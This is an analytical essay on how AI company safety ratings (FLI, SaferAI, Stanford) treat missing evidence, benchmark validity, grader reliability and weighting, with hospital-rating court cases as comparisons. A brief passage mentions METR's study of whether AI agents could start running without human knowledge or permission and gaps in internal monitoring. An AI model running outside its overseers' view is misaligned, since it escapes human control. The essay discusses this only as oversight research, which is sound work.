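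Marking these eight indicators generously would still not give Mistral a good grade. Suppose the experts weighted all indicators equally and gave Mistral zero on each of the eight. Changing those eight marks to an A would raise its overall score from 0.33 to about 1.0, a D.

Mistral could meet most of the other requirements without closing its models. FLI found no mention of tests for biological or cyber capabilities in the documentation of Mistral's main model, and no public programme to reward people who find flaws. Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but has not done so. Testing before release is arguably more important for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

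Mistral also does badly on public positions. FLI calls it the most dismissive of the nine developers about the risks of the most advanced AI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mensch also said that Mistral would not slow down. These remarks may help predict what the company will do, but they don't show how it tests its models.

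The scores are weak evidence that publishing model weights lowers a developer's rating. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their most advanced models and average 0.56 overall, while the six developers that keep theirs secret average 1.63. But Z.ai scored higher than xAI, whose main model is closed. With only three open developers in the index, nobody can separate the effect of openness from differences in size, money or national regulation.

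### The 2023 dispute over BLOOM-Z

A similar objection arose when Stanford's team published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. BLOOM-Z, an open model from the international research collaboration BigScience, scored 53%. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), a critique on the blog of the open-source research group EleutherAI, rescored it at 85%. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so they had an interest in a higher score.

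The critics of the BLOOM-Z score thought that more than ten questions made no sense for a research model that anyone can download. One was what share of applications came from each market sector, which the researchers could not know without monitoring users. They also objected that BLOOM-Z lost points for not declaring policies on storing and selling user data, even though the project ran no service that collected any.

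The other complaint was that the graders had missed published evidence. They gave BLOOM-Z no credit on the question of who owned the computers that trained it, although the answer was in its research paper, which its documentation linked to. The Stanford team could have corrected this error in collecting evidence without changing the rubric. The inapplicable questions, however, were a fault in the rubric, because a grader who followed it perfectly would still have deducted the points. Together with disputes over how to read BLOOM-Z's licence, these complaints account for much of the gap between the two scores.

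The EleutherAI critics also disputed what the word "transparency" means. Researchers usually call a model transparent if they can examine its weights and training data, but the critics counted just 3 points out of 100 for those two things. GPT-4 scored 48%, although its developer disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. The critics concluded that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, and warned that large firms could raise their scores by hiring people to write documentation.

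The Stanford team defended the rubric in correspondence that the critics quote, saying that publishing weights could earn points on six indicators. The critics replied that GPT-4, whose weights are unpublished, had earned five of those six. The team also said it would award points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. That rule is fair for a company with customers, but it gives a research project with no users points for denying something that nobody would suspect.

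The 2025 edition addresses part of the criticism. Its notes and examples for each indicator, and the researchers' discussions with the companies, should reduce missed evidence and confusion about the rules. These steps don't settle whether a transparency index should give more weight to documents or to open access.

Mistral has a weaker case than BLOOM-Z had. It is a company that sells commercial services, and most of the indicators on which FLI found little evidence apply to it. Mistral's complaint would be more persuasive if the company listed the indicators it considers inapplicable and gave a corrected score, as the critics did.

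### What the benchmark scores add

Benchmarks supply four of the index's five outcome indicators. They avoid the problem of judging a company by its documents, because a model must respond to actual requests. These are the average scores that FLI's experts saw:

| Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
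| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

FLI had no results for Meta's main model, so Meta's D- for Current Harms must rest on other evidence.

HELM Safety combines five tests. Four concern harmful requests, and the fifth, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about social bias. FLI's table appears to count BBQ in Mistral's average but not in Google's. Google's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its listed average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on BBQ, and its listed average of 0.67 includes that score. Counting BBQ for both would give Google 0.70 and Mistral 0.67, while excluding it for both would give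 0.87 and about 0.80. Either way, the gap between them would fall from 0.20 to 0.07 or less.

Such low BBQ scores may reflect wrongly formatted answers rather than bias. BBQ offers three answers, so random guessing should give about 0.33. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format gets no credit.

Most of the tests on harmful requests have a different weakness: they leave little room to tell good models from better ones. In their audit of HELM Safety, Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four relevant datasets were saturated, meaning that almost every model passed almost every item (average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94). Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, still separated the models clearly.

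HarmBench's score, however, is the one that mixes several behaviours. Refusal of direct requests correlated at 0.785 with refusal of requests set inside a longer scenario. Performance on copyright items correlated less closely with these two, at 0.451 and 0.603 respectively.

The copyright items can't explain Mistral's poor result. Its model scored 0.47 on HarmBench, where a quarter of the items concern copyright. Even if it failed all of those, it scored only 0.63 on the rest. Anthropic's model scored 0.94 overall, so it must have scored at least 0.92 on the rest. Mistral's model also came last on the other three benchmarks in the table.

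To check whether HarmBench treats equally able models from OpenAI and Anthropic alike, Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by their estimated overall ability to refuse, then compared how often each developer's models in the same band passed each item. They also simulated 5,000 sets of results with no difference between the developers to see how large a gap could arise by chance. Thirteen items had a larger gap than that, but only one did once they matched models separately on each kind of item.

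This doesn't prove that the two developers' models behave alike. The researchers estimated ability from the same items they were testing, so the estimate could hide a real difference in how a developer handles one type of request. Two AI judges scored the responses, and a response counted as safe only if both gave it full marks. Google, which competes with both developers, funded the study and employs some of its authors.

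The same method gives some evidence on Mistral's objection. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open-weight models 0.507, but matched models from the two groups did not differ on any item, so a few unfair questions don't explain the gap. But the method would miss a bias that affected all items equally. For example, a developer might leave refusals to the companies that build products on its model, and the model would then do badly on every item. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst on tests of how models behave as autonomous agents.

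A benchmark result also depends on who or what judges the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated this effect from the effect of the choice of questions. They gave 13 open-source models all the questions from five benchmarks that draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They then scored every response by each benchmark's method, which made 25 combinations of question set and scoring method.

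The scoring method greatly affected how many responses were rated unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions' own method rated 97% of responses to that benchmark's questions unsafe. JailbreakBench's method, which rates a response unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, gave that rating to 12% of the same responses. Changing the scoring method typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099). However, this held for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

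Rankings were more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. The safest model stayed among the safest three in every comparison, while one in the middle moved by nine places. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm, with an average correlation of 0.842 for fraud but only 0.290 for privacy. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another may therefore depend on the benchmark used.

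FLI doesn't use these five benchmarks, and the 13 models are mostly small or specialised, so the numbers don't apply directly to FLI's results. But FLI's table has a similar pattern. Mistral is last on all four benchmarks and Anthropic is never below third, while Z.ai ranges from first on AIR-Bench to sixth on HELM Safety. FLI's benchmarks are better evidence that Mistral's model refuses the fewest harmful requests than they are of the order of the developers in the middle.

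## Does a low grade show unsafe practice or only silence?

A benchmark tests a model directly, so a company can't score badly on it just by publishing little. Most other indicators depend on what the company chooses to publish. If it never explains who has the power to stop a release, a rater can't tell whether nobody has that power or the company just hasn't written about it.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose. It also can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Journalists and whistleblowers sometimes reveal what a company has kept private, but they are more likely to expose a failure than a well-run safety team.

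Stelling and colleagues write that SaferAI's method may underrate developers with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and overrate developers that make detailed promises and don't keep them. They give xAI as an example of a broken promise. The company committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers usually report such results.

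SaferAI defends its low marks for silence by saying that it chose practices a company ought to document publicly. That justifies a low score for the company's framework, but it doesn't show that the company's practices are unsafe. For instance, seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. A large company may well have auditors who review its AI work but not mention them in its framework, so the 0% doesn't show that nobody checks the work.

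### Google DeepMind's objection

The Guardian's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) covered FLI's finding that no company deserved more than a D for existential safety planning. Google DeepMind objected that the ratings did not take account of all its safety work. The evidence that would test this depends on which work the company had in mind:

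- **Published work that the raters overlooked:** DeepMind could list the documents, and the raters could grade it again with those included.
- **Published work that the rubric excludes:** SaferAI ignores research papers, for example, so new grading under the same rules would change nothing. The dispute would be about whether the exclusion is reasonable.
- **Unpublished work:** someone independent would have to inspect it.

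Other developers should get the same opportunity, since they may have uncounted work too.

Any undisclosed safety work would have to be substantial to change DeepMind's position much. Its overall score in FLI's Summer 2026 edition was 2.01, and to rise from a C to a B- (2.7), it would need to gain about 0.7 points in every domain. DeepMind answered FLI's survey for that edition and still got a C, the same grade as in the previous one. A failure to reply can't explain the 2026 grade, although DeepMind may have practices it didn't describe in its answers.

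More safety research also wouldn't answer some of the raters' criticisms. FLI says it is unclear which body inside DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. If such a body exists, DeepMind could refute the criticism by naming it and publishing its powers. DeepMind's lowest score in SaferAI's study was 11%, for governance. Stelling and colleagues object to DeepMind's reliance on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and only firmer commitments would meet that objection.

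### When is silence a bad sign?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers may be right to assume the worst about a seller that doesn't disclose its quality. Good sellers gain by disclosing, so those that stay silent are probably bad.

Suppose developers' true safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and any developer can prove its score for free. If customers assume a silent developer scores 50, every developer above 50 gains by revealing its score. The remaining silent developers then average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs too. The average falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst have no reason to disclose.

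If AI companies were in this position, raters could safely give the lowest mark for missing evidence. But the argument assumes that disclosure is free, that outsiders can check it and know the developer has the information, and that customers penalise silence.

A cost changes the result considerably. Suppose disclosure costs a developer the equivalent of 30 points. It will disclose only if its score minus 30 is higher than the average score of the silent developers. If every developer below some cut-off *t* stays silent, their average is *t*/2, and a developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent:

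*t* − 30 = *t*/2, so *t* = 60

Developers with scores anywhere from 0 to 60 stay silent, and they average 30. The average for all developers is 50, so silence is still evidence of a below-average score. But a rater who gave every silent developer a zero would score them 30 points too low on average.

AI developers have several reasons to keep quiet that have little to do with poor practice, including security. Details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and details of how testers drew out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone else do the same. One FLI indicator rewards companies for sharing those testing methods, so a developer could lose credit for withholding them as a precaution.

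Legal liability is another reason for companies to disclose little. California can fine a developer for violating its own safety framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create this liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about training data, over which they face copyright claims. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Silence about training data may therefore reflect legal advice, but the company may have received that advice because it did something wrong.

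Disclosure rules also vary between countries. American and European raters are used to companies that publish documents about how they govern themselves, while a Chinese developer may deal mainly with its regulator. FLI included Chinese law in its background notes so that graders wouldn't mistake this difference for neglect. FLI says the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The notes could therefore have made these grades too generous, if graders gave companies credit for rules they don't follow well.

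There is also little sign that customers penalize developers enough for withholding information to make them disclose it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of Stanford's 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

Silence is more suspicious on some indicators than on others. A company can easily publish its whistleblowing policy without helping criminals, so not publishing one is a fairly bad sign. Silence about the details of its computer security is much weaker evidence of poor practice, because those details could help criminals.

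### How far could missing evidence move a score?

A rater can avoid guessing by publishing the range of scores that the evidence allows. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted indicators. Public evidence shows that a developer meets four and fails three, and the developer discloses nothing about the other three. Its true score is then between 40%, if it fails all three undisclosed indicators, and 70%, if it meets them all.

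A rater who counts undisclosed indicators as failures would publish a score of 40%, while one who leaves them out would publish 57%, or four out of seven. Each score depends on an assumption about what the company hasn't disclosed, so it is less precise than it looks.

For *n* equally weighted indicators, of which a developer meets *m* and leaves *u* undisclosed, the lowest possible score is *m*/*n* and the highest is (*m* + *u*)/*n*. Here are the ranges for three invented developers:

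| Developer | Met | Unmet | Undisclosed | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% to 70% |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% to 70% |
| C | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% to 90% |

If undisclosed indicators count as failures, B scores 60% and A scores 40%. But their ranges of possible scores overlap. If A meets all three of its undisclosed indicators and B fails its only one, A scores 70% and B scores 60%. C is safer than both on this rubric, whatever A and B have left undisclosed.

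A developer is certain to be ahead of another if its lead in met indicators is larger than the number of indicators the other has not disclosed. C meets four more indicators than A, which has not disclosed three, so C must be ahead. B meets only two more than A, so the order of A and B is uncertain.

The economic argument can narrow the range. If silence is a bad sign, A should meet its undisclosed indicators at no higher a rate than its disclosed ones, of which it meets four out of seven. Its expected score is then at most 57%, below B's minimum of 60%. Someone who thinks A has good reasons for secrecy could reject that assumption and conclude that either A or B might score higher.

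These ranges assume that the published evidence is correct. If one of the four indicators A met is a promise that the company doesn't keep, A's true score could be as low as 30%.

SaferAI publishes a mark for every company on every criterion, so its grades can be turned into ranges, at least roughly. Anyone could treat the zeros it gives for silence as unknown and see which companies' positions depend on them. FLI's published grades can't be turned into ranges because its experts grade whole domains.

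### Do companies score higher when they prepare their own evidence?

Stanford's 2025 transparency index suggests that a company's score depends heavily on the effort it puts into disclosure. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the six for which the researchers gathered the information (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which wrote their own reports, averaged 78 out of 100, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

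Wan and colleagues read this as a sign that effort raises scores. A company's staff can find documents that an outsider would miss, and they can publish new information while preparing the report. If so, Mistral and xAI might have scored higher with no change in how they build their models.

The difference could also arise because open companies are more willing to write a report, so IBM might have scored well even if Stanford's team had done all the work.

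Both explanations are probably partly true. When companies prepared reports for the 2024 edition, they disclosed new information on many indicators, so preparing a report can raise a score. In 2025, OpenAI prepared a report and Anthropic didn't, but Anthropic still met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, plus others that OpenAI missed.

Stanford could separate the two effects by scoring each company first on its public documents alone, then again with its report included. The increase would show how much the report added to the score.

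Rewarding this effort makes sense in an index of transparency, but in a safety rating it is a source of bias.

### The hospitals that didn't answer a survey

American hospitals have gone to court over what a rater may conclude when a hospital does not provide information. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, gives hospitals safety grades from A to F twice a year. Most of its data come from reports that hospitals must file with the federal government, and the rest come from a voluntary survey.

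Leapfrog used to fill gaps in the survey data with averages or other public information. In 2024 it began giving the lowest rating to hospitals that hadn't supplied data on four measures: electronic prescription ordering, bar-code checks on medicines, intensive care staffing, and hand hygiene monitoring. Mayer (2026), in *U.S. judge rules Leapfrog's safety ratings were unfair to nonparticipating hospitals*, reports that these measures could make up about a third of the final grade.

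Five Florida hospitals owned by the Tenet Healthcare chain stopped answering the survey in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. That year they scored a total of 370 out of 400 points on the four measures. Under the new method they scored 60, according to Healthcare Dive. In spring 2025, three of the hospitals got an F and two got a D, and they sued.

At the trial in January 2026, Leapfrog's lawyer made an argument much like Grossman's and Milgrom's. She said the easiest way for the hospitals to challenge their grades would have been to show good safety data, and they hadn't produced any "because it is not good". Judge Donald Middlebrooks saw "a certain hubris" in the claim that hospitals skip the survey to hide poor safety. Witnesses had testified that the survey takes a lot of time, so a hospital could have other reasons to decline.

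In March 2026 Middlebrooks ruled that the method had no scientific basis and that the grades were deceptive and unfair under Florida law, and he ordered Leapfrog to remove them. But as Stet News' *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) points out, he did not find that the hospitals were safe. Federal ratings gave one star out of five to four of the hospitals and two stars to the fifth. A Mayo Clinic service ranked all five in the bottom fifth of American hospitals.

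Those ratings don't depend on Leapfrog's survey, so they are good evidence that the hospitals had real problems. But they aren't fully independent of each other or of Leapfrog, because all three raters use data that hospitals file with the government.

It is also unclear how much the disputed method affected the grades. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reports that the judge found no conclusive answer, although he thought several considerations supported the hospitals. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, said the method had not harmed their grades. The four measures carried a lot of weight, but she could still be right if the hospitals did badly enough on the other 28. In that case, Leapfrog could have reached roughly the right grades with an invalid rule.

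To comply with the ruling, Leapfrog left about 450 non-participating hospitals ungraded in spring 2026, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). Despite that headline, the case is still open. Leapfrog filed its opening appeal brief in September, and a schedule from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) sets 18 December as the deadline for its last brief. LaPointe's *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has also sued Leapfrog and Binder over failing scores for hospitals that didn't take part.

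Leaving hospitals ungraded has a drawback too, because a dangerous hospital can avoid a bad grade by ignoring the survey. Leapfrog could instead have graded the hospitals that didn't respond on the data they must file, and shown how much the missing answers might change the grade. AI raters get far less of their evidence from mandatory reports, so the range of possible grades for a developer that doesn't respond would be wider.

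FLI penalizes silence less than Leapfrog did. It has no rule that turns a missing survey answer into the lowest mark on several indicators, and a missing reply directly affects only one of its 37 indicators. SaferAI's rule is closer to Leapfrog's, since it gives 0% for anything a framework leaves out. But SaferAI says it scores frameworks, whereas Leapfrog presented its grades as a full and accurate picture of patient safety.

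### What inside access can add

Someone with access to a company's staff, systems and records can check practices the company doesn't publish. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring that did not appear in public documents.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already used inside information from several companies to examine whether AI agents there could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. FLI's index covers this subject poorly. The companies gave METR models to test and information about their practices. METR combined these with public documents and the results of an exercise in which testers worked inside a company to probe its safeguards.

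Inside access could also help a developer that has disclosed too little. If Google DeepMind has good safeguards that it doesn't want to describe in public, an inspector could confirm them. But when access is voluntary, companies can choose whom to let in and what to show them.

Outside audits may soon become more common. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord covers five of the nine developers in FLI's index and leaves out Mistral and the three Chinese companies.

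On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The December deadline is only for hiring the auditors, so their findings will take longer to support or contradict a grade.

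The audits will help outsiders judge a rating only if the auditors are independent and publish enough of what they find. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise or independence. For a similar reason, FLI asks companies in its latest survey about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators. An auditor's report that only the company's board can read would give raters no new evidence.

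However, auditors could check the indicators on which a company has disclosed nothing and state whether it meets each one, without publishing sensitive details. For developer A in the example above, that would replace a range of 40% to 70% with a single score. It would also weaken the best excuse for secrecy, because an auditor can confirm that a company guards its model weights well without revealing the details to thieves. If a company refused even a confidential check, outsiders would have more reason to suspect that its practice is poor.

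## Would other graders or other weights change the result?

An auditor can confirm what a developer does, but someone still has to decide what grade those practices deserve, and two competent graders could disagree about the same evidence. A low grade is weak evidence of poor practice if it depends on who graded the developer or on one debatable set of weights.

### How FLI's panel reaches a grade

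FLI assigns its seven experts to domains that match their expertise. The experts grade whole domains and can add a written justification to each grade. FLI then averages their grades, weighting each domain equally.

FLI set no weights for the indicators inside a domain, so experts who agree on every indicator can still give the domain different grades. Suppose two experts agree that a developer deserves a B (3.0) for its legal structure and a D (1.0) on each of the three whistleblowing indicators. If one weights the four indicators equally, the result is 1.5, a D+. If the other gives legal structure 70% of the weight, the result is 2.4, a C+, which is almost a full grade higher.

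The Future of Life Institute (FLI) left the weights open so that its experts could emphasise what they considered most critical. An expert might decide that one grave incident outweighs several good benchmark results. But FLI accepts that this freedom makes it harder to keep the grading consistent.

The experts' comments illustrate the problem, because they explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also reversed earlier bans on military use, as Anthropic has, and xAI and Mistral seek defence contracts too. The experts may have marked these other companies down without saying so, since comments were optional.

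Because FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, outsiders can't answer some basic questions:

- How many experts graded each domain?
- How far apart were their grades?
- Would a developer's grade change if FLI left out the harshest or the most generous expert?
- Did Existential Safety get the lowest grades because practice is worst there, or because stricter experts graded it?

The answers could matter for close results. If five experts graded each domain, one expert raising one grade from a C to a C+ would add 0.01 to the developer's overall score (0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6). Two such changes would raise OpenAI's score from 2.28 to 2.30, a C+. FLI's report already gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

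Confidentiality may help experts grade frankly, especially if they work with people at the companies. FLI could keep that benefit and still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades in each domain.

SaferAI discloses much more about its scoring. For each of its 780 scores, one per company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations they relied on, their reasoning and their suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. They also publish their weights. A company that thinks it deserved 50% rather than 25% on a criterion can find the relevant passage and contest it.

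Publishing the reasons for the scores doesn't show that other graders would agree, however. Only one researcher gave the first score on each criterion, and the two colleagues who checked it knew what it was. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between graders who scored independently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree, particularly where a company's wording is ambiguous. SaferAI could measure how much graders disagree by asking outsiders to score a sample of the 780 pairs without seeing the original scores.

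### How reliable is an average of seven grades?

Reliability between graders is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between developers that graders tend to agree on, rather than from individual graders' errors. It runs from 0 to 1.

Averaging several graders' scores raises reliability. Suppose one expert's grades have a variance of 10 units, with 4 from differences that all graders see and 6 from the expert's own errors. That expert's reliability is 4/10, or 0.4. If seven such experts make independent errors, averaging their grades keeps the 4 units but cuts the error variance from 6 to 6/7, or about 0.86. The average then has a reliability of 4/4.86, or about 0.82.

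The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the general formula in 1910. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Reliability of one grader | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The 0.4 is an assumption, because outsiders don't know how closely FLI's experts agree. Averaging would help less in a domain that only three of them graded.

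A rough calculation suggests which gaps between developers could be due to chance. Suppose an expert's grade typically differs by 0.7 points from the grade a very large panel would give, and five experts graded each domain. If their errors are independent, the typical error would be about 0.13 in an overall score and 0.18 in the gap between two developers. On these assumptions, chance could explain Alibaba Cloud's lead of 0.22 over xAI but not Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta.

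If all the graders were too harsh, averaging their scores wouldn't correct for it. Their shared harshness would lower every grade but not change the ranking. Anthropic would have got a B if the panel was too harsh by 0.34 points in every domain, but an A only if it was too harsh by 1.34 points.

A shared outlook can also distort the ranking. For example, graders might all think worse of companies that oppose AI regulation and mark down their testing as a result. In the calculation above, suppose 1 of the 4 units on which graders agree comes from this attitude rather than from safe practice. The average still has a reliability of 0.82, which would hide the problem, but safe practice explains only 3/4.86, or 62%, of the variation in grades.

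### Does the panel share an outlook?

FLI chose the experts for their knowledge and for having no conflicts of interest, and they volunteered for the work. Besides Russell, Zeng and Revanur, they are:

- Robert Trager, who directs Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative and joined the panel for this edition
- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal
- Tegan Maharaj, who studies responsible AI at the business school HEC Montréal
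- Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

There are good arguments for a panel like this. Judging a plan to control very powerful AI takes specialist knowledge, and many people who have it acquired it because the risks worried them, so a panel without them would know less. FLI also avoided an obvious conflict of interest by not letting companies' employees grade their own industry. The panel mixes technical and policy experts from several countries, and keeping most of the same members between editions makes the grades easier to compare over time.

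The main objection is that FLI picked the graders and holds strong views on the subject. One of the index's stated aims is to put reputational pressure on companies, and people who think companies already take enough care are less likely to volunteer as graders for that purpose. Krueger initiated a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, and Russell signed FLI's letter on superintelligence. FLI's published biographies don't describe any of the seven graders as a specialist in auditing or in the safety of an older industry such as aviation. Such a specialist might grade more leniently or more strictly than the panel.

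The experts' comments show that they don't all think alike. One argued that companies rely too much on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Another complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and overlook deaths that are already happening. Some experts found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others also noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies still failed the governance domain.

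The panel's make-up is therefore a reason to check whether it graded too harshly, but not proof that it did. FLI has published its grading sheets, so a university or standards body could ask a second panel of experts with different views to grade the same evidence. Both panels could also grade a few invented developers, to show whether one panel was stricter in general. Mistral or Google DeepMind could pay for such a test, as long as they didn't choose the graders.

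### Do the domain weights decide the result?

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on composite indicators in 2008. It recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying debatable choices, such as the weights, to see how much the result changes. A simple version needs only FLI's published domain grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than the other six developers in every domain, so no choice of domain weights can put any of the six above them. The overall score is a weighted sum of the six domain scores, and a developer that scores higher in every domain will have a higher sum whatever the weights. The letter grades don't show exact scores, but a higher letter always means a higher score. Even if FLI graded each developer by its worst domain, the three leaders would get a D+, a D+ and a D, and the other six would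 fail.

Anthropic would also stay first under most weights. OpenAI scores higher only in Risk Assessment, where both got a C+, so the gap there must be less than 0.4 points. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment counted for at least 57% of the total.

The lower rankings depend more on the weights. Z.ai beats Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 overall, although Alibaba has the better grade for governance. If Alibaba's lead in that domain is half a point, raising the weight of governance from 16.7% to a little over 18% would swap their places. Based on the letter grades alone, dropping Current Harms would lift xAI from seventh to fifth, but the unrounded scores could change that.

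Different weights would not make anyone's grade good. The table shows each developer's score without Existential Safety, the domain with the lowest grades. These scores are ranges because FLI publishes only letter grades for the domains. It seems to round these down too, since Meta's domain grades couldn't average 1.32 if FLI rounded to the nearest letter. The last column gives each developer's best domain grade, which is the highest overall grade it could get under any weights.

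| Developer | Published score | Without Existential Safety | Best possible grade under any domain weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85 to 2.93 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40 to 2.48 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15 to 2.21 | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44 to 1.58 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92 to 1.06 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.90 to 1.04 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.78 | D |
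| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.56 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 | D- |

Dropping the domain where it scored lowest would raise Anthropic from a C+ to a B-, still short of the 3.0 needed for a B. It could get a B+ only if almost all the weight went to Information Sharing. The choice of domain weights therefore can't explain the low grades, which must come from the companies' practice, the evidence, the indicators or the standard the experts applied.

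SaferAI's scores follow the same pattern. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, helped by its higher governance score of 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Governance counts for 25% of the total. If it counted for less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions weighted equally, OpenAI would come first. But no company reaches 50% in any dimension, so no weighting of the four could bring a company's overall score to 50%.

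This analysis doesn't cover the weights inside FLI's domains, which might matter more. If experts weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the three whistleblowing indicators would count for 4.2% of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator for 1.7%. FLI may have good reasons to care so much about whistleblowing, but this difference comes from how many indicators it put in each domain.

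### When one measure decided hospitals' safety scores

A US hospital proved in 2018 that a rating's weights were faulty. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, has rated American hospitals from one to five stars since 2016. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had five stars. The data for July 2018 showed that it had improved in many areas, according to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*, but a preview of the new ratings gave it three stars.

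CMS sorted 57 measures into seven groups. It chose the weight of each group, such as 22% for safety of care, but used a statistical model to set the weights of the measures within each group. In this model, a single hidden quality drives all the measures in a group, and each measure's loading shows how closely it follows that quality. Loadings were higher for measures that correlated with others in the group and for measures that covered more patients.

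Six of the safety group's eight measures counted infections, one covered complications after hip and knee replacements, and the last, PSI-90, combined ten rates of events such as falls and sepsis after surgery. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (YNHHSC/CORE, 2019), which a Yale research centre prepared for CMS, shows that PSI-90 historically had a loading above 0.90, while no other measure had one above 0.20.

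In a standard model of this kind, a measure with loading *λ* has a weight proportional to *λ*/(1 − *λ*²), so a loading of 0.9 gives about 23 times the weight of a loading of 0.2. The Journal of AHIMA reports that Rush rebuilt the agency's model and found that PSI-90 accounted for about 98% of a hospital's performance in the safety group. PSI-90 therefore determined more than a fifth of the overall score, compared with less than 3% if the eight measures had counted equally.

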